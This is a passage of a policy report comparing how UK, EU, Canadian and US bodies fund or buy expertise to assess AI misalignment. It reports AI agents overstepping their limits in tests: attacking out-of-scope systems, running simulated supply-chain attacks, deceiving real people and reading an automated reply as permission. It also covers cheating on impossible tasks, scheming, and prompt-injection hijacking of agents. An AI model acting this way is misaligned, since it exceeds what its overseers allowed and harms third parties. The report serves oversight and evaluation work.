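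The set-up also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI noted that the instructions listed which systems were in and out of scope, but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. UK AISI accepted that this may have been a cause, but it also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

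UK AISI's own staff discovered the problem and did the first analysis. Its Security Team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The testers began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, staff searched the records of all 122 runs with automated tools and read the important parts themselves.

The same staff had also made the mistakes. They had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and, as the institute admitted, did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described the institute on his blog as having "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Even a very capable in-house team can miss a risk in its own tests, which is a good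 reason to let outsiders review those tests.

Some outsiders became involved afterwards. UK AISI planned an independent review by METR, and GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, helped remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 records. In October, UK AISI published a follow-up post on why the model had acted as it did. UK AISI does not credit an Alignment Project grant holder in any of its published descriptions of the incident.

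### Testing GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour

The incident gave UK AISI a detailed record of a model deceiving real people to complete a task. Few researchers outside the developers had anything like it. The institute soon used this knowledge when, according to Transformer, it designed a new test to simulate the summer's incidents and find out whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and the runs took place in a simulation with the cyber classifiers switched off.

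Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though other numbers of runs are possible. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimates would be too imprecise for the decimal places to matter.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An assessor could see that as a misunderstanding or as a convenient excuse. The testers then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet, which makes it harder to attribute the attacks to the wording alone.

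The main weakness of the result is that Astra may have noticed the simulation. A model that notices a simulation might attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, or behave better because it suspects a test. UK AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, said in Astra's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing) that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely to take destructive actions when browsing or doing office work.

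Both sets of results could be correct. Most of OpenAI's tasks were probably ordinary work, whereas UK AISI gave the model a hard problem and a tempting way to cheat. Ryan Greenblatt helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July. Transformer reported that he told readers he was not encouraged to see specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to almost zero. He suspected that OpenAI had removed particular symptoms without changing what caused them. UK AISI's result fits his explanation but does not prove it, because UK AISI did not investigate causes in its test.

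An official with only the system card would have thought Astra was safer than Sol in this respect. The government's test served the purpose of assessment capacity by giving that official a reason to doubt it.

The test also shows how quickly an in-house team can work. UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July and tested Astra before OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September. If the test drew on that incident, as the fake identities and malicious code suggest, the staff built and ran it in about five weeks. By comparison, the Alignment Project gave researchers six weeks to write their first short application.

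UK AISI lists the Astra test as the Red Team's work. The institute thought it could use the same method on a much larger scale to look for known failures, with the help of information from past incidents. It considered it much harder to find a failure that no earlier model has shown, and called this an urgent open question. Grants for longer-term research might be more useful for this problem than for building the next version of a known test.

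### What the Alignment Team's research added

The Alignment Team's contribution is harder to trace because the team mostly wrote about methods and arguments. For example, several AI companies and researchers have considered letting AI agents do most of the research on how to align their successors. In May 2026 four UK AISI researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that this could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

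Under the plan, people first establish that one generation of agents is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Those agents then help to study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, and they help to assess the generation after that. An undetected error at any step could lead people to trust a misaligned system, which would then help to assess its successor.

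Bowkis and colleagues think errors are likely in two places. Researchers cannot directly measure what they care about, since nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from the results about what the model would do. People are often bad at this judgement, and an agent that learns from their approval may learn to produce work that looks right to them.

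The other difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that a safe model would always produce and a scheming model would produce half the time. If the results are independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing all ten, so the official can lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

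Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, and that there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every time. Its chance of passing all ten is then

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. This is more than 90 times the official's first answer, although every paper reported its result correctly. The numbers are invented, but the paper uses a similar case of ten studies with a shared assumption.

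Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share assumptions too, but they expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents can also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent includes the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

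In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The paper's central claim is that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way, because the first clear sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use. Someone who expects misaligned models to fail in small and visible ways first will find the argument less worrying. The incidents of 2026 partly support that view, because people noticed the misbehaviour before it did serious damage, but they do not show that a more capable model would be as easy to catch.

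The paper also has little direct evidence on how often reviewers would miss such errors. It cites figures from developers, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. To find out how serious the problem is in practice, they propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

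There is no public sign that the paper changed an assessment. It came out after the April sabotage tests, and the July incident seems to have prompted the Astra test. No one who wrote either sabotage report also wrote the paper or is thanked in it. The people it thanks for comments include Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who have led alignment research at Anthropic. Colleagues can talk without recording it in the acknowledgements, but the Alignment Team's work had a clearer documented connection to a developer than to the government's own testers.

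An official reading Anthropic's August risk report could still use the argument to ask which supports for a claim depend on the same assumption. The official could ask the same question about UK AISI's tests, because both rounds of sabotage testing used Petri and AI graders.

Bowkis and colleagues compare the people who would supervise automated research to a funding body that judges the results of a grant. Like those supervisors, a sponsor who receives a polished final report has to judge work that someone else did, and may miss the same sorts of errors.

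### Where the expertise came from

Outside help is easier to find in UK AISI's capability tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that UK AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's own cyber security authority, helped review the network's security design. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

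The network was suitable to contract out because a government can check whether a firm has built a network well much more easily than it can check a misalignment test.

The table compares the four assessments of behaviour with this test of capability.

| Assessment | Who did the testing and analysis | Known outside contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Research sabotage, November 2025 | Red Team | Anthropic: Petri, early access, models' reasoning |
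| Research sabotage, April 2026 | Red Team, with a creator of Petri as co-author | Anthropic: Petri, early access |
| Unsanctioned actions, July 2026 | UK AISI's testers and Security Team | Anthropic and OpenAI: models without cyber classifiers; METR: planned review |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Red Team | OpenAI: early access without cyber classifiers |
| Company network, December 2026 (capability) | UK AISI | SpecterOps: building the network; National Cyber Security Centre: design review |

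In-house staff led all four assessments of behaviour, and the developers were the most important outside contributors. No Alignment Project grant holder is known to have contributed. UK AISI did not name the builders of the two ranges it used in July, so a contractor may have been involved in that assessment.

The lack of grant holders among the people who did these assessments is weak evidence against the grants, because the funded projects had hardly begun. UK AISI published the first assessment before it made any awards and the second less than ten weeks after announcing them. Even the Astra test came about six months into projects that could last two years. Assessments from 2027 and 2028 will be a much fairer test of whether the funded research helps.

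Author lists also leave out much of what people learn from each other, such as a tip that a sponsor hears on a monthly call and passes to a tester. Some of the in-house expertise came from outside, with staff who had learned their trade at AI companies and universities.

These are only the assessments that UK AISI chose to publish or that became public after something went wrong. The institute also works with developers in private, and it may rely more on contractors or academics in that work. But confidential tests would be the hardest for outside academics to join, since the developer would have to agree to let another person see an unreleased model.

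## Funding or buying expertise outside the assessing body

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it can do most of its published testing itself. Other governments depend more on outside experts. The European Commission has hired contractors, while Canada and the United States pay for safety research through bodies that do not assess frontier models. Britain does some of both, since UK AISI also buys tests and the research agency ARIA runs its own large programme.

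### The European Commission's tender

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can monitor developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model. In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help with this work, in a tender worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

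The tender has six parts, called lots. Five cover different risks, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot. Misalignment falls mainly under the loss-of-control lot, which SamuelK described as covering systems that become too autonomous, deceptive, or hard to control or align.

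| Lot | Value | Contractors named in announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini, Wavestone, LNE |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (as a subcontractor) |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
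| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not named |

The announcements come from the winners or the press. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the role of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, announced its own selection. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* does not name the tender, but describes work that matches the cyber lot. None of them names the winner of the loss-of-control lot.

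That lot is about a fifth of the total. FAR.AI's contract runs for three years. If the loss-of-control contract does too, it is worth about €600,000 a year, which would pay for four specialists at an assumed €150,000 each, including overheads. Four good specialists can build useful tests, but they would have little time left to run them on every new model.

The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, sets out much the same work for the contractors in all five risk lots. They will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much risk is too much. They will also build new tests, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The AI Office can order more complex evaluations when it needs them, and the contractors will brief it regularly on new models, incidents and testing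 methods.

Suppose a loss-of-control workshop considers a model that writes software for a bank and secretly adds security flaws. The AI Office and its contractor might decide that one such flaw in every 10,000 tasks would be too many. The contractor would then build a test, which would need about 30,000 runs without such a flaw to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. The result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in the test as at the bank. An official who had helped choose the limit would know which assumptions it depended on and could revise it if banks began using the model for far more tasks, while one who had only received the finished template might keep using the old limit.

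The workshops could therefore teach officials a lot, if the officials who attend will also judge developers' reports. They also give the AI Office more control over the questions than a grant gives a funder.

The new tests will be private to the Commission, so developers can't train their models on them as they could on a published benchmark. But the contractors' staff will know how the tests work, and some of them may later work for a developer. Confidentiality terms can stop them from passing on the tests, but stopping them from using what they learned about which tests a model treats as real situations is much harder.

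SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, will also check the quality of biological tests and collect human scores for comparison, and it plans studies that compare models with experts (SecureBio, 2026). If a model scores higher than most virologists on a virology test, an official has some idea of what the score means. Misalignment has no such obvious standard. Employees sometimes sabotage their employers, but nobody can look up how often a person would do so in the model's situation, and a model, unlike a person, can run as a thousand copies at once.

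SamuelK, whose company helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders routinely went to "the same standard consultants", who knew the paperwork but not the subject. He has a commercial interest in more specialists bidding, though his complaint is plausible. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people not to bid without a partner, which would rule out solo bids from many alignment research groups. The eventual winners were research non-profits, consultancies and LNE, France's national testing laboratory.

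### Whether the AI Office can use what it buys

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. People with a cybersecurity background should be good at containing a dangerous test, but they may have less experience of working out whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

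A unit of 40 is large enough to supervise several contractors, and the AI Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The panel advises on methods for evaluating models and assessing risk, according to CAIS (2026), a non-profit whose researcher Mantas Mazeika joined the panel. Its members could tell officials that a contractor's test was weak, but their occasional advice can't replace staff who read the transcripts.

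The tender took more than six months, which is longer than one might expect for a contract. It was open for bids by 20 July 2025, and FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026. The Alignment Project took about as long from launch to awards, but it had to choose among more than 800 applications. Once the contract is awarded, the AI Office can request an urgent briefing or evaluation under it, which should be much quicker.

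The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and one set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may then evaluate a model itself. The contractors' private tests would matter most in such an evaluation.

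There is no public sign yet that a loss-of-control test built under the tender has changed the AI Office's view of a model. The work has probably been under way for less than a year, and a regulator would have good reasons to keep such a test confidential. But under the contracts the results go directly to the AI Office, which can demand access to a model when it needs to use them.

### What UK AISI bought

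UK AISI buys outside expertise through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI's largest published contract for evaluations went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, on 1 July 2025. The contract covers research and tests of models' cyber and autonomous capabilities and is worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million.

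DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses, so there was a market to buy from, at least for capability tests. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. A 10-point lead on quality, out of 100, was therefore worth as much as a 35-point lead on price. This weighting gives bidders less reason to save money by building poor tests, provided that UK AISI can judge their quality.

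The published description of the work covers research and evaluations to support decision-makers but does not list particular tests. This breadth may be deliberate, because when a new model appears, a partner with a broad contract can move to a new problem without a long negotiation over the specification.

An earlier contract put more distance between UK AISI and the people who built its tests by placing a company between them. In October 2024 Smarter Society won £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations. UK AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests of dangerous capabilities in its collection (DSIT, 2025). It would receive the finished tests, but when one gave a strange result, staff would need to reach its designer to find out why, perhaps long after the designer had moved on to other work.

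DSIT set up the fund quickly by using a list of suppliers it had already approved. Bidding closed on 9 October 2024, and Smarter Society won the contract and started work on 21 October. The contract ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, which left everyone involved a little over five months. That is enough time to adapt an existing test, but probably not to invent a good test for deception and check whether models can detect that it is a test.

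A contract with Faculty, a London AI company, ended on the same day. Faculty received £298,630 to map how attackers could get around the safeguards of several commercial AI systems. DSIT (2024) expected the company to be a "significant strategic collaborator" of UK AISI's safeguards team and to contribute directly to its models of system security. This arrangement is better for learning because the company was working on the same problem as the team that needed the results.

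UK AISI has also paid for an outside review of how it assesses risk. SaferAI, the Paris organisation that later joined FAR.AI's consortium, won the £63,542.92 contract in October 2025 as the only bidder. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) attributes this to a lack of competition "for technical reasons", which suggests that DSIT thought nobody else could do the job. A review like this costs little compared with building tests, and it could reveal a mistake common to all of them.

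These four contracts total about £7.7 million, a little over a quarter of the £27 million in the Alignment Project. None is mainly about misalignment. The Rethink Priorities contract comes closest, because a model that can act on its own for long periods could do more harm if it were misaligned. But a test of that ability doesn't show whether the model would use it against its users.

UK AISI had shown interest in buying a wider range of tests. When DSIT invited suppliers to a meeting in February 2025, the subjects listed included "Persuasion and Deception" and "Autonomous Systems". UK AISI also hoped its contracts would help a market for safety research grow, according to its notice *AI Strategic Business Partner*. If they do, contracts could increase the number of people who know how to build tests, much as grants are supposed to increase the number of alignment researchers.

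The public notices describe what UK AISI wanted and how much it agreed to pay. They are poor evidence of what its staff learned, and they can appear late. The notice for the Smarter Society contract came out in October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the work was due to finish.

### When a contractor's test goes wrong

In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during tests run by a firm called Irregular. Irregular was working for the developers, so the incidents aren't evidence of poor government supervision. They are still a warning to governments that plan to hire similar firms, because Meta and Google employ many people who understand AI models, and that expertise was not enough to keep the tests contained.

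In-house testing can go wrong too, as UK AISI's own incident in July 2026 showed, but AISI's staff could at least read the agents' records and stop the runs themselves. A customer can do this only if the contractor has given it live access to the records and the authority to stop a test. Otherwise it has to wait for the contractor to notice and report the problem, and the contractor may be reluctant to report it for fear of losing the business.

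A government could write much of this into its contracts by requiring continuous monitoring, a limit on which systems the model can reach, immediate notice of anything unexpected and a full copy of the records. Its own staff would then need to check that the contractor was following these rules, preferably before the first run. Checking this is the job of an intelligent customer, and it requires people who have run a dangerous test themselves.

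The records are also useful to the assessor after the danger has passed, as they seem to have been when UK AISI designed its Astra test. A contractor's two-page summary alone would give a government much less to build on.

### Canada's research programme

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, the research organisation that also administers the Canadian grants in the Alignment Project, and researchers choose the questions for that part. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, handles government-directed work on questions that officials need answered.

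Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes the CIFAR programme as a core component of the institute and says it leads its research "independently". This independence should help the programme attract academics, and makes it easier for them to publish results that embarrass a company or a minister. But it also means no official can tell a CIFAR researcher to drop a project and find out why a new model behaved strangely.

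CIFAR's programme covers much more than misalignment. In March 2026 it awarded more than C$1 million for research on sociotechnical problems, about as much as it had set aside for Canadian projects in the Alignment Project. Only part of the programme's research would help a Canadian official judge a developer's claim about covert sabotage.

The official might learn more from testing models with other governments. In 2025 Canada took part in a joint exercise with Singapore, Britain, Japan and others to test AI agents, mainly for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weak cybersecurity. Such exercises let a small team see how more experienced testers work. There is no public sign that CIFAR's research has changed a Canadian assessment of misalignment, but the four Alignment Project grants it announced in February 2026 have had little time to produce results.

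### American research money and a small assessor

The United States has larger research funders than Canada, but a similar gap between them and the people who test models. US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had already awarded $10.9 million, partly from philanthropic funds, in its first round of grants for safe learning systems in 2023.

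NSF awards grants much as the Alignment Project does, but it doesn't test frontier models; US CAISI does. CAISI's staff therefore don't read hundreds of grant applications, and they don't get the overview of the field that UK AISI's staff got from running their own fund.

The defence research agency DARPA gives its researchers closer direction. A programme manager defines a technical problem, hires teams to work on it, and can end a project that misses its targets. One DARPA programme, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. That could eventually help an assessor, but DARPA's first duty is to the armed forces, whose questions differ from those of an official reading a developer's safety report. Programme managers also usually leave after a few years, and the agency then has to rely on its records and contractors for what they learned.

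The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, with US CAISI and NSF as partners. Transformer noted that the Alignment Project, launched a week later, was similar to what the plan had called for. The plan also directed federal agencies, including US CAISI, to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers. This second recommendation supports the first, because a partner with too few specialists would struggle to influence the programme or use its results. But the plan only listed policies and did not include a budget for either.

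US CAISI has bought some expertise directly, through a contract with SecureBio for biological evaluations. This was SecureBio's first major government contract for such work, and its second was with the European Commission. As in Britain, the known purchase was a test of what a model can do, in a subject where the government can find established experts.

There is better evidence from the United States that an assessor can use outside research without a contract. In January 2025 the institute that became US CAISI described testing whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. It used AgentDojo, a free set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. The strongest attack in the original set worked 11% of the time. UK AISI's red team helped develop new attacks, and the best of these worked 81% of the time.

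An official who had only run the published test would have thought the agent much safer than it was. The research gave the two governments a starting point, but they needed capable staff of their own to find out how far off the first result was. This isn't direct evidence about misalignment, because hijacking is a security problem in which the harmful goal comes from an attacker, but a published test for sabotage could easily understate the risk in the same way.

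Officials also learn from meetings. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave governments private demonstrations and advice on scheming and loss of control. It met members of US CAISI and the EU AI Office, according to its *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts*. A demonstration can quickly persuade an official that a danger is real, but it is less useful for learning how often the danger occurs, because the organisation has chosen which example to show.

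### ARIA's search for mathematical guarantees

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's funding, and is meant to produce a different kind of evidence. Its researchers want to use groups of AI agents to model critical systems and prove them safe. ARIA chooses the projects, but its staff do not have to assess frontier models.

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of the teams are designing mathematical languages for describing a system's surroundings (a "world model"), what counts as safe, and a proof that a controller meets that standard. The proof is a certificate that others can check efficiently. This would suit a government with few specialists, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

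One of the projects concerns "supermartingale certificates". A simple example shows the idea. Suppose that an AI system controls the cooling of a battery. Each minute, the battery's temperature rises by one degree with probability 1/3 and falls by one degree with probability 2/3. It becomes dangerous at 10 degrees above its starting point. Let x be the number of degrees above the start, and give each temperature a danger score of

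V(x) = 2^(x − 10)

The score is 1 at the dangerous temperature. When the temperature rises by a degree the score doubles, and when it falls by a degree the score halves. The expected score one minute later is therefore

(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V

On average, the score does not rise. A standard theorem then implies that the probability of ever reaching a score of 1 is at most the starting score, which here is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An official can check this with a few lines of arithmetic, without running millions of simulations or understanding how the AI system works.

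The official does need to know that the probabilities are right. If the temperature is actually as likely to rise as to fall, the battery will eventually reach the dangerous temperature, even though every step of the original proof was correct. Engineers can measure the probabilities for a battery, but nobody has anything near a complete world model for a language model that talks to millions of people and writes its own software.

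ARIA's results could therefore help an assessor approve a limited use, such as an AI system that controls part of an electricity network, long before they help judge whether a general-purpose model is scheming. The programme was also taking applications for work on cybersecurity, where the rules of the system are much easier to write down. At least seven of its theory projects had closed, while at least 11 were still active. A closed project may simply have finished, but its researchers will move on, and UK AISI would have to make an effort to learn from them before then.

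### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Money | Who sets the questions | Planned route to assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU tender | €9.08 million, with €1.8 million for loss of control | AI Office, in workshops with contractors | Private tests, briefings, evaluations on request |
| UK AISI's contracts | About £7.7 million in four contracts | UK AISI | Tests and reports for its own teams |
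| Canada's CIFAR programme | Part of C$50 million over five years | CIFAR and the researchers | Publications and contact with the institute |
| US research funders | $10.9 million in NSF's first safety awards, plus DARPA's programmes | NSF's researchers; DARPA's managers | Publications, and a recommended joint programme |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | ARIA | Published languages, tools and proofs |

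The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they do not measure how much each government spends on assessing misalignment. Only the EU tender has a published figure for assessing misalignment, and that figure is one of the smallest in the table.

Contracts gave the assessor the most control over the questions, but they weren't always fast. DSIT chose a supplier 12 days after bidding closed because it had a list of approved suppliers, while the Commission's open tender took more than half a year. A government that wants speed in an emergency has to sign the contracts beforehand. It can then call on people who already have security clearance, computing facilities and some knowledge of what officials need.

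Each source of expertise can have conflicts of interest. A researcher with a CIFAR or NSF grant has little reason to please an assessor or a developer, although some academics hope for a job in industry. A testing firm may have several developers as customers, and could lose work if it becomes known for harsh reports. In-house staff avoid that conflict but may be reluctant to criticise a test their colleagues designed, which is one reason UK AISI's small contract with SaferAI was a good idea.

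Different governments also buy from some of the same organisations. SecureBio has worked for US CAISI and the European Commission, and SaferAI for the Commission and UK AISI. These organisations can carry lessons from one government to another, and may end up knowing more about government testing than any single government does. But if two governments buy essentially the same test, the second result adds little. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, two independent tests would both miss it 4% of the time, while two copies of the same test could both miss it 20% of the time.

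Most of the practical knowledge stays with whoever did the work. Under a contract, a government can at least require the code, the records and training for its staff, and can ask its own people to work beside the contractor. A separate research funder usually receives a final report, and the assessor may not receive even that unless someone there knows the project exists. Published work can still be very useful to an assessor, as it was to the two governments that improved AgentDojo's attacks, but both had staff who could analyze how the test worked.

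The comparison can't show whether the route each country chose explains how well it assesses misalignment. The AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacked when it began, and UK AISI had a head start in testing. They also differ in staff numbers, pay and relations with developers. Any of these differences could matter more than whether a government used grants or contracts.

Whether a government uses outside expertise also depends partly on the staff it already has. A body with few specialists may hire contractors because it cannot do the work itself. If its assessments are weak, the cause may be the shortage of specialists rather than the contracts, and the assessments might have been worse without the contractors. Publications alone are also not a fair basis for judging results, because UK AISI publishes many of its tests, while the AI Office has asked for tests that it can keep private.

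A single government could run a fairer comparison. It could give an in-house team, a contractor and a group of grant holders the same model, in which researchers had hidden a flaw, and see which of them found the flaw with the same time and access. It could then ask officials who had not taken part to explain each team's evidence and repeat the key test. This would show how much of the knowledge had reached the people who have to make the decision.

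## Staff departures and money in 2026

In May 2026, three months after UK AISI announced the 60 Alignment Project grants, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said he would leave. In June he and other members of the Alignment Team, which ran the programme, joined researchers from the non-profit Timaeus to found a research organisation called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. In July the organisation announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

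Some of the people who had read the 800 applications and worked with the shortlisted teams were leaving just as the research began, which was bad timing if the institute was to learn from its grants.

### Who left, and why

Three of Resolution's seven founders came from UK AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four came from Timaeus, which studies how a neural network's abilities develop during training. The founders said that "more researchers" from the Alignment Team were joining them, so UK AISI lost at least five people in total.

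Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that runs a podcast, that he left "for family reasons". It was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. A higher salary or a second round of grants might not have kept him.

That does not explain why his colleagues went too. In their joint case for the new organisation, the founders argue that different approaches to alignment can fill each other's gaps, but only if the people working on them talk all the time. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have very few chances to learn from each other. The founders cite their own earlier work together as an example.

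The Alignment Team still existed in August, when the programme's home page, run by the UK AI Security Institute, offered grant holders the team's support. But anyone who takes over from a sponsor who left has to rely on the written record alone.

A grant programme has to allow for normal staff turnover. If one in five of the institute's researchers left each year (an invented rate), a sponsor would have a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of still being there at the end of a two-year project. If each project had two sponsors whose departures were independent, the chance that at least one remained would be 87%.

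Colleagues left together in June to keep working together, so a second sponsor from the Alignment Team would have given little protection against losing the first. A second sponsor from the Red Team would have been more likely to stay and better placed to use the results.

### How large Resolution's grant is

The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by its own announcements. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times as large. The unconditional part of the grant, $108 million, is three times the size of the Alignment Project and about nine times what Coefficient Giving spent on all its technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project launched.

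The Alignment Project spread its money over many teams, most of which have support from a university or another employer, while Resolution has to pay for its own staff, offices, security and computing. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, a large office in Berkeley, and some researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

Much of the money will go on AI, because the founders want AI systems to do a growing share of the research, which requires a great deal of computing power. They first aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, and at least ten times more if the early work goes well. The July grant met their first target almost at once, whereas the Alignment Project had taken several months to raise its last £12 million.

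Irving said the Alignment Team's grants had been a bet on "field building", meaning more people and institutions working on alignment, and that Resolution was making a different bet by "pivoting more to the machines". It still wants researchers, but plans to hire experienced ones rather than train people who need a lot of supervision. The founders acknowledge that this could leave fewer opportunities for people early in their careers. They also expect to compete for senior researchers with other new organisations, which already have too few.

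This difference in strategy makes it harder for a government to recruit, because a large organisation that hires only experienced people draws from the same small group that UK AISI needs most.

### The second round that did not open

In March 2026 the Alignment Project's web pages said that a second round of funding was expected that summer. By August the home page said that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes.

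Neither Irving nor UK AISI has attributed this to the departures, although part of the team that ran the first round had left by then. There are other possible explanations. Little money was left over from the first round, so a second one needed new funding as well as new staff. Ministers or managers may also have wanted grants closer to the institute's testing. Or the people who believed most in the programme may have changed their minds about the best use of their time, as Irving's remark about machines suggests.

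If UK AISI delayed a second round because it lacked money, it could run one as soon as it found new funders. If it lacked people who could judge 800 proposals on complexity theory, interpretability and economics, more money would not help until it had hired them. If managers wanted more relevant research, the delay could improve the state's ability to assess misalignment.

Whatever the reason, the gap hurts researchers. Teams that narrowly missed out in the first round may have kept a proposal ready for the summer, and some will have moved to other work. An academic considering the field also needs to believe that funding will continue after the first grant ends.

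Two outside commentators think UK AISI should leave this kind of work to others. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them by, for example, "becoming a research funder". "Becoming" is an odd word here, because the institute had already funded research on a large scale, but the concern about staff time is reasonable.

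The objection is stronger for some staff than for others. The first round may have taken about 2,000 hours, a small fraction of the technical staff's total time. But most of those hours had to come from the few people who understood the proposals, who were also the hardest to replace.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a compromise for larger research programmes. UK AISI would work with ARIA to develop an agenda in one or more neglected areas, such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. UK AISI would help set priorities and lend its technical teams, while ARIA would presumably do most of the administration. This would save time and might keep the research relevant, but UK AISI's staff would learn less about the field if they left selection to ARIA.

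### Pay, recruitment and new leaders

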